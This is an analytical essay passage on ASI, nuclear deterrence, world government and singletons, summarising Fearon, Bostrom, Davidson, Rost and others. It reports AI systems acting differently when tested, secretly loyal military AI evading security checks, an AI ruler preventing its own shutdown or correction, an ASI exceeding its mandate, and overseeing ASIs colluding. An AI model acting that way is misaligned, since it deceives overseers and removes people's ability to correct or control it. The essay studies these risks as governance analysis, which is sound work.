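Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways AI might let a state escape nuclear retaliation. Better sensors and analysis might make the oceans "transparent" and expose nuclear submarines. AI might also find mobile missile launchers on land, or make a missile defence that no retaliation could get through. They distinguish this kind of "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could overpower others with, say, cyberweapons and advanced drones but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. They also argue more generally that ASI would speed up all later military inventions, including some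 nobody has thought of yet.

Fearon argues the opposite in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, and could never test the operation. To illustrate with numbers that are not Fearon's, an attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. The defender could meanwhile add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random so that no intelligence could predict them. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

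Economic growth would not remove the problem either. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the US economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon expects AI to help armies take land from states without nuclear weapons, and perhaps marginal territory from states with them. Such gains would fall well short of the power to rule the world.

His argument is strongest where the attacker must succeed at many separate tasks. It is weaker if an ASI could find one flaw that disabled everything at once, because the chances of succeeding at each task would no longer be independent. Fearon thinks a cyberattack on command systems would have only a temporary effect, and that states could guard against it. He admits he does not know what a country could do about an AI able to brainwash or extort its leaders, but he regards speculation about unlimited powers as a poor basis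 for policy. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They quote Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who wrote in 2024 that an ASI would have powers "humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". If so, Deudney's claim that conquest is closed holds only for a world without ASI.

Fearon has the stronger argument about any particular weapon, because he can name a countermeasure to each one. But nobody can name countermeasures to inventions that do not exist yet. Countermeasures also take time to build, so whether other states can finish them soon enough depends largely on how far ahead the leading state is and how quickly AI improves.

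The leading state may not stay far ahead for long. Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals could catch up quickly and at little cost by stealing a project's research and trained models. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

How much a short lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. That would be very useful in a war, but it seems unlikely to defeat a large nuclear arsenal. A decisive advantage would require much faster progress or a much longer lead.

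Leaders might attack even if Fearon is right, because they would act on what they believe. Mueller makes this point in the same collection, where Miles Brundage also warns that a state might feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

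### A singleton by consent

AI might also help states avoid the war. Rendall and colleagues note that it could monitor arms control agreements and might enable countries to make binding commitments. Brundage suggests tracking large computing resources, so that inspectors know what most of the advanced chips are being used for and little capacity is left for secret projects. Such checks could support an agreement not to build ASI, or help states build it together and form a singleton by treaty.

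A binding commitment would solve the problem in the worked example. Suppose the two states jointly built the AI that would run the singleton, and designed it to protect a 40 per cent share for the weaker state whatever the stronger one later wanted. The promise would then be credible, and neither state would have a reason to fight. This solution goes further than anything Rendall and colleagues propose, but it follows from Fearon's theory. It would also answer Waltz's point that states will not give their powers to an agency that cannot protect them.

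The weaker state would have to be sure that the AI would keep the bargain. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often detect when people are testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Even if an AI honoured the agreement in every test, an inspector would not know what it would do once it was in charge. States also need the guarantee before one of them has a decisive advantage, when the available AI may not be good enough to provide it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to their survival, and rely on inspection instead. But inspection works by warning a state in time to respond, and once a singleton has formed, the state may no longer be able to.

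The states would also have to agree on the shares. In Fearon's theory, each would want at least as much as it could expect to get by fighting, and states have reasons to exaggerate their strength. AI makes that strength harder to judge because outsiders can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. AI could also make threats binding. Rendall and colleagues mention that it would create new opportunities for coercion, so a state might sign the treaty only because its rival had set up an attack that would launch automatically if it refused.

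Fearon describes an older remedy that does not depend on trusting an AI. A rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their rivals gain territory in compensation. The leader in AI could share its chips and models, so that no state led by enough to impose a singleton alone. Its rivals would then have less reason to attack and would keep some bargaining power if they later chose to unite. The leader would have to give up the advantage it had been racing for, and would probably agree only if it thought the alternative was war.

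## Could an AI singleton, once formed, break down into civil war?

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton could not break down into civil war, because a world order that falls to rebels was never a singleton. But the definition does not resolve Waltz's doubt that anyone could build and maintain a centre strong enough to qualify.

The definition also rules out less conflict than it appears to, because it covers only threats to the singleton itself. Two provinces could fight a long and bloody war over a border while both obeyed the centre on everything it cared about, if the singleton chose to allow it. The definition may allow a palace coup too. If the commander of the guard murders a world dictator and takes over his armies, the world still has a single decision-making agency at the highest level, with a new person in charge. Rome remained an empire through the murders of many emperors, although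 the struggles to succeed them sometimes became civil wars.

Bostrom leaves open how long a singleton would last. He writes that one "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging. He thinks AI and other technologies could help a singleton form, but cryptography could make it harder to run one that relies on strong central control.

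Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and he sees reasons to favour a good one. It could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. It could prevent a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared. It could also stop a state or small group from using a technical breakthrough to take an enormous share of the world's wealth.

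The main risk is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many ruins itself, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and reformers can learn from more successful societies. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself as a precaution. That would also preserve the heterogeneity that Waltz thought would make a world government so hard to hold together.

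### The cost of holding the world together

Until now, holding a state together has taken many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and an even larger number of informers to watch some 16 million citizens, yet the regime collapsed that year. At the same ratio of full-time staff to citizens, a world government would need more than 45 million secret police.

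Anyone a ruler relies on can refuse orders, leak plans or change sides. The men who tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A ruler therefore has to pay, persuade or frighten a lot of people, which limits what he can do to everyone else.

Advanced AI could remove much of a government's dependence on human cooperation. Software could read messages and watch camera footage without informers, while robots and drones policed the streets and fought battles. If AI also ran the factories and tax offices, a general strike would do the government little harm. Fearon and Laitin found that rebels survive where the state cannot locate them, and automated surveillance would leave few such places. Differences within the population would also matter less, because robots would have no family ties to the people they police.

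This answer to Waltz is much nastier than Wendt's, but it is also more direct, because it does not require people everywhere to feel that they belong to one community.

However, AI might also help rebels. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, could produce a "despotic Leviathan" through surveillance and control. They also warn of an "absent Leviathan", in which private groups with AI gain so much power that the state loses its legitimacy. A singleton would avoid the second outcome only if it kept the best systems out of other hands, which is difficult when people can copy software.

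A ruler with an automated army would no longer need his soldiers' consent, but he would still need the machines to do what he wanted. Anyone who could secretly change the machines' instructions would command the army.

### Who would revolt?

Waltz claims that a strong centre is a prize worth fighting for, but he leaves out the chance of success. Some invented numbers show the difference this makes. Suppose that capturing a weak world government is worth 100 to some group, which has a 20 per cent chance of success and would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won. Its expected gain is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so it has reason to revolt.

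Suppose AI makes the centre far stronger. The prize rises to 1,000, but the group's chance of success falls to 0.1 per cent. The expected value of revolt is then 0.001 × 1,000 − 10 = −9, so the group does not revolt.

A general, or an engineer with access to the system that directs the robots, might have a 5 per cent chance of seizing power. A coup is therefore worth 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40 to this insider. With the same chance against the weak government, the insider would have expected to lose 5. Strengthening the central government has deterred the rebels but given the insider a reason to attempt a coup, so the danger is now a coup rather than civil war.

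Harsher punishment would help only if it raised the loss above 50, and an official who already expects to die in a purge has little to lose. There may also be many insiders. If ten each tried once, with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40 per cent.

These numbers apply to attempts to capture the centre. Secessionists want independence, which does not become more valuable merely because the centre controls more wealth. They might want it more if the centre treated them badly, but their chances of winning it would be poor.

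In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a very small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The developers of military AI could secretly make it loyal to themselves in a way that security tests fail to detect. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons and launch cyberattacks.

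Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the most capable ones, and buying AI for critical functions from independent suppliers. They write about national governments, but their argument seems stronger for a singleton, because no foreign power could shelter the deposed leaders or help restore them. A singleton that ran on one AI system also could not spread its risks among suppliers. If a coup partly succeeded and left rival factions with parts of an automated army, the result would be a civil war.

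### Who holds the controls?

If a person or small group rules through AI, Waltz's point about the prize still applies almost fully, though only insiders have much chance of winning it. His point about the effort needed to hold the parts together mostly no longer applies. The people at the top would have good reason to fear each other, and the ruler's death would reopen the contest. A coup could also bring an AI to power. One commenter on Davidson and colleagues' work argues that plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power it had seized.

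If an AI itself rules, a general has no office to seize, so he would have to change the AI's goals or switch it off. He could do this only if its designers had left him a means of access. Removing all such access would prevent coups but also make any mistake in the AI's goals permanent. Waltz's idea that organisations work to preserve themselves might still apply, since an AI can pursue few goals after someone has shut it down. But Bostrom warns against assuming that a machine would have the habits of a large bureaucracy, including the urge to expand its powers. War inside such a singleton seems to require that the AI run as several copies whose goals diverge, or that its designers built it from rival systems.

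*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, a paper published by the International Center for Law & Economics, gives a fairly hopeful account of an acquisitive ASI with no rivals. Because the ASI could keep taking a share of everything people produced, it would have an "encompassing interest" in their output and, like a rational autocrat, would not plunder them. People would then have less reason to rebel. But the argument works only while human output is worth having. If machines could produce the same things more cheaply using the same land and energy, the ASI would lose its reason for restraint.

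If several states share control of one system, most of Waltz's argument applies again. Suppose that five states run it by majority vote. Any three can direct it against the other two, who have reason to resist before it acts. If all five must agree, any one of them can stop the system from acting, and it may be unable to prevent a member from leaving. These two cases correspond to Waltz's strong and weak centres. The states could also fight by ordinary means, because some would probably keep armies and the data centres would have to be on some state's territory. Wimmer and colleagues' finding about infighting among elites who share power also suggests a risk of conflict.

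The states could try to avoid this by having the AI enforce their founding treaty against all of them, even if a later majority objected. But then the AI would rule, and the states would only have chosen its first instructions.

### Peace without an exit

A singleton that nobody could overthrow might be free of civil war and still be horrible to live under. The economist Bryan Caplan considers the worst version of this in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he starts with how short-lived the main totalitarian regimes were. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years before foreign armies destroyed it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives.

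Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or merely unlucky. To last, a totalitarian state must find successors who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it must either expose possible successors to their influence or fall dangerously behind. A world government would have no such rivals, so it could shut out that influence without falling behind. Caplan therefore thinks the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. On Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

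Three regimes are not much evidence about how long a totalitarian state would last without rivals. Herb Kahler, a reader of the 2005 post, also pointed out that a world government would have no foreign enemy to excuse extraordinary powers. Despots can find enemies at home, though, and their victims would have nowhere to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes a similar point about milder governments, that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet".

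An AI ruler might never need a successor, which would spare it a risk that adds up over time. If a regime changes rulers every 25 years, and each change carries a 20 per cent risk that the regime falls or softens, it has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk is only 1 per cent, the chance rises to 67 per cent.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, because a computer can store a detailed statement of goals, keep many copies, and compare them to correct errors. People, by contrast, forget what their founders wanted or stop caring about it. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel defines *lock-in* as an AGI singleton whose values do not change over time.

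They show that such an order may be technically possible but leave open whether anyone will build it. Keeping a perfect copy of a goal is easier than making an AI that reliably pursues it. A dictator might lose power to his own machines if he could not make them reliably pursue his goals. If he could, he might never lose power, an outcome that Deudney fears from a despotic world state and Wendt thinks unlikely.

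Michael Dickens goes further in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026). He argues that democracy depends on a balance of power in which no one person can do too much damage, and that ASI would end that balance even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. In his example, the head of an ASI programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, decides to take over. If the president sends soldiers, the ASI can defeat them, and if Congress passes a law, DARPA can ignore it.

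Dickens sees two ways out. AI might improve slowly and remain widely distributed, so that no new generation could overpower all the copies of the last. But he thinks the most advanced AI is too expensive to distribute widely, and that distributing it would make misuse easier. Alternatively, the ASI itself might protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's liberties. It would then have to resist attempts to change that goal, so its makers could not correct a mistake in it. Protecting today's democracy forever might also prevent people from finding something better.

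One commenter replies that many rival developers in different countries are more likely to produce a messy balance than a monopoly. He adds that the United States could not govern Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq despite its overwhelming force, that nuclear weapons did not lead to totalitarianism, and that insiders often resist illegitimate seizures of power. Another objection is that AI confined to data centres would still need energy and workers from the surrounding country. On LessWrong, a reader of Dickens's essay doubts that the dictatorship would be global but agrees that ASI, or even AI that replaces human labour, would probably destroy liberal democracy.

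The objection about many rivals is strong before a singleton exists but has little bearing on what happens afterwards. The wars and the nuclear comparison are weaker evidence than they look, because American forces needed local cooperation, which a government of machines might not need, and a nuclear weapon cannot patrol a street or read anyone's letters. The need for energy and workers does limit early AI, though this limit would shrink as robots took over power stations and repairs. Together the objections make Dickens's "strong default" look overconfident about the path to a singleton, but they are less reassuring for people already living under one.

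### Could a constitution restrain it?

In 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk to oppose a structure for OpenAI under which he could "become a dictator" if he chose to, as the political scientist Andy Hall recalls in Reason (2026). In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), Hall argues that constitutions work by deterring abuses of power, and that dividing power is one way to do this. He cites Polybius, who thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and assemblies could check one another.

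Dividing power would also help deter the insider in the earlier example. Suppose that taking over requires three people. Each can expect only a third of the prize, and the risk of betrayal might halve their chance of success to 2.5 per cent. Each would then expect to gain about 8 and lose 10, so the coup would no longer be worth attempting.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2024 essay in *Isonomia Quarterly* by Deudney and Devanshu Singh, whose subtitle links the control of ASI to "republican constitutionalism". In the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of republican political theory, people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. By this standard, even a benevolent ASI would dominate people if nobody could challenge it. Deudney's negarchy suggests an alternative in which several bodies, like the agency with the launch codes,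 each hold part of what the system needs in order to act.

The people holding those parts would have to understand what they were approving. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that checks on a superintelligence could fail at this point. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited job, such as verifying a treaty, under human institutions that can suspend or dissolve it. He excludes world government and assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so a singleton would be a harder case.

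A weakness in one check on an institution usually doesn't weaken the others. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. Rost argues that with an ASI these checks would weaken together, because all of them require overseers who can judge its performance for themselves. As an illustration, if three checks each miss an abuse 10 per cent of the time, all three miss it once in a thousand cases when they fail independently, but once in ten when they all fail for the same reason.

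The power to shut down an ASI might not help, since the ASI could perhaps prevent its use. Rost compares this with Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC and who resigned after sixteen days. Cincinnatus had the power to resist, but he lived among people who could judge and punish him. An ASI would have to accept correction willingly, or its designers would have to find a safeguard that no amount of intelligence could defeat. Nobody has demonstrated such a safeguard.

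Rost also describes how a limited ASI could gain authority without seizing it. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it performed the first ones well. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards. A singleton could form this way without a war or coup, and people might notice only when they tried to take back a power.

One objection is that Rost's conclusion is built into his premises, because he takes theories that require people to understand their rulers and applies them to an AI that people cannot understand. He replies that his tests give varied results for existing institutions, which shows that the tests can distinguish between those institutions, but not that any ASI could pass. He is more persuasive when he accepts that the theories may need revising. People can also check some things they could never have produced, such as a mathematical proof,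 but it is much harder to check whether a policy is fair or would have worked better than one nobody tried.

Rost suggests having several ASIs with different objectives watch each other. This might restore independent checks if the systems did not collude. But each would need enough power to stop the others, so if they no longer accepted the procedure for settling their disputes, they would already be armed for a civil war.
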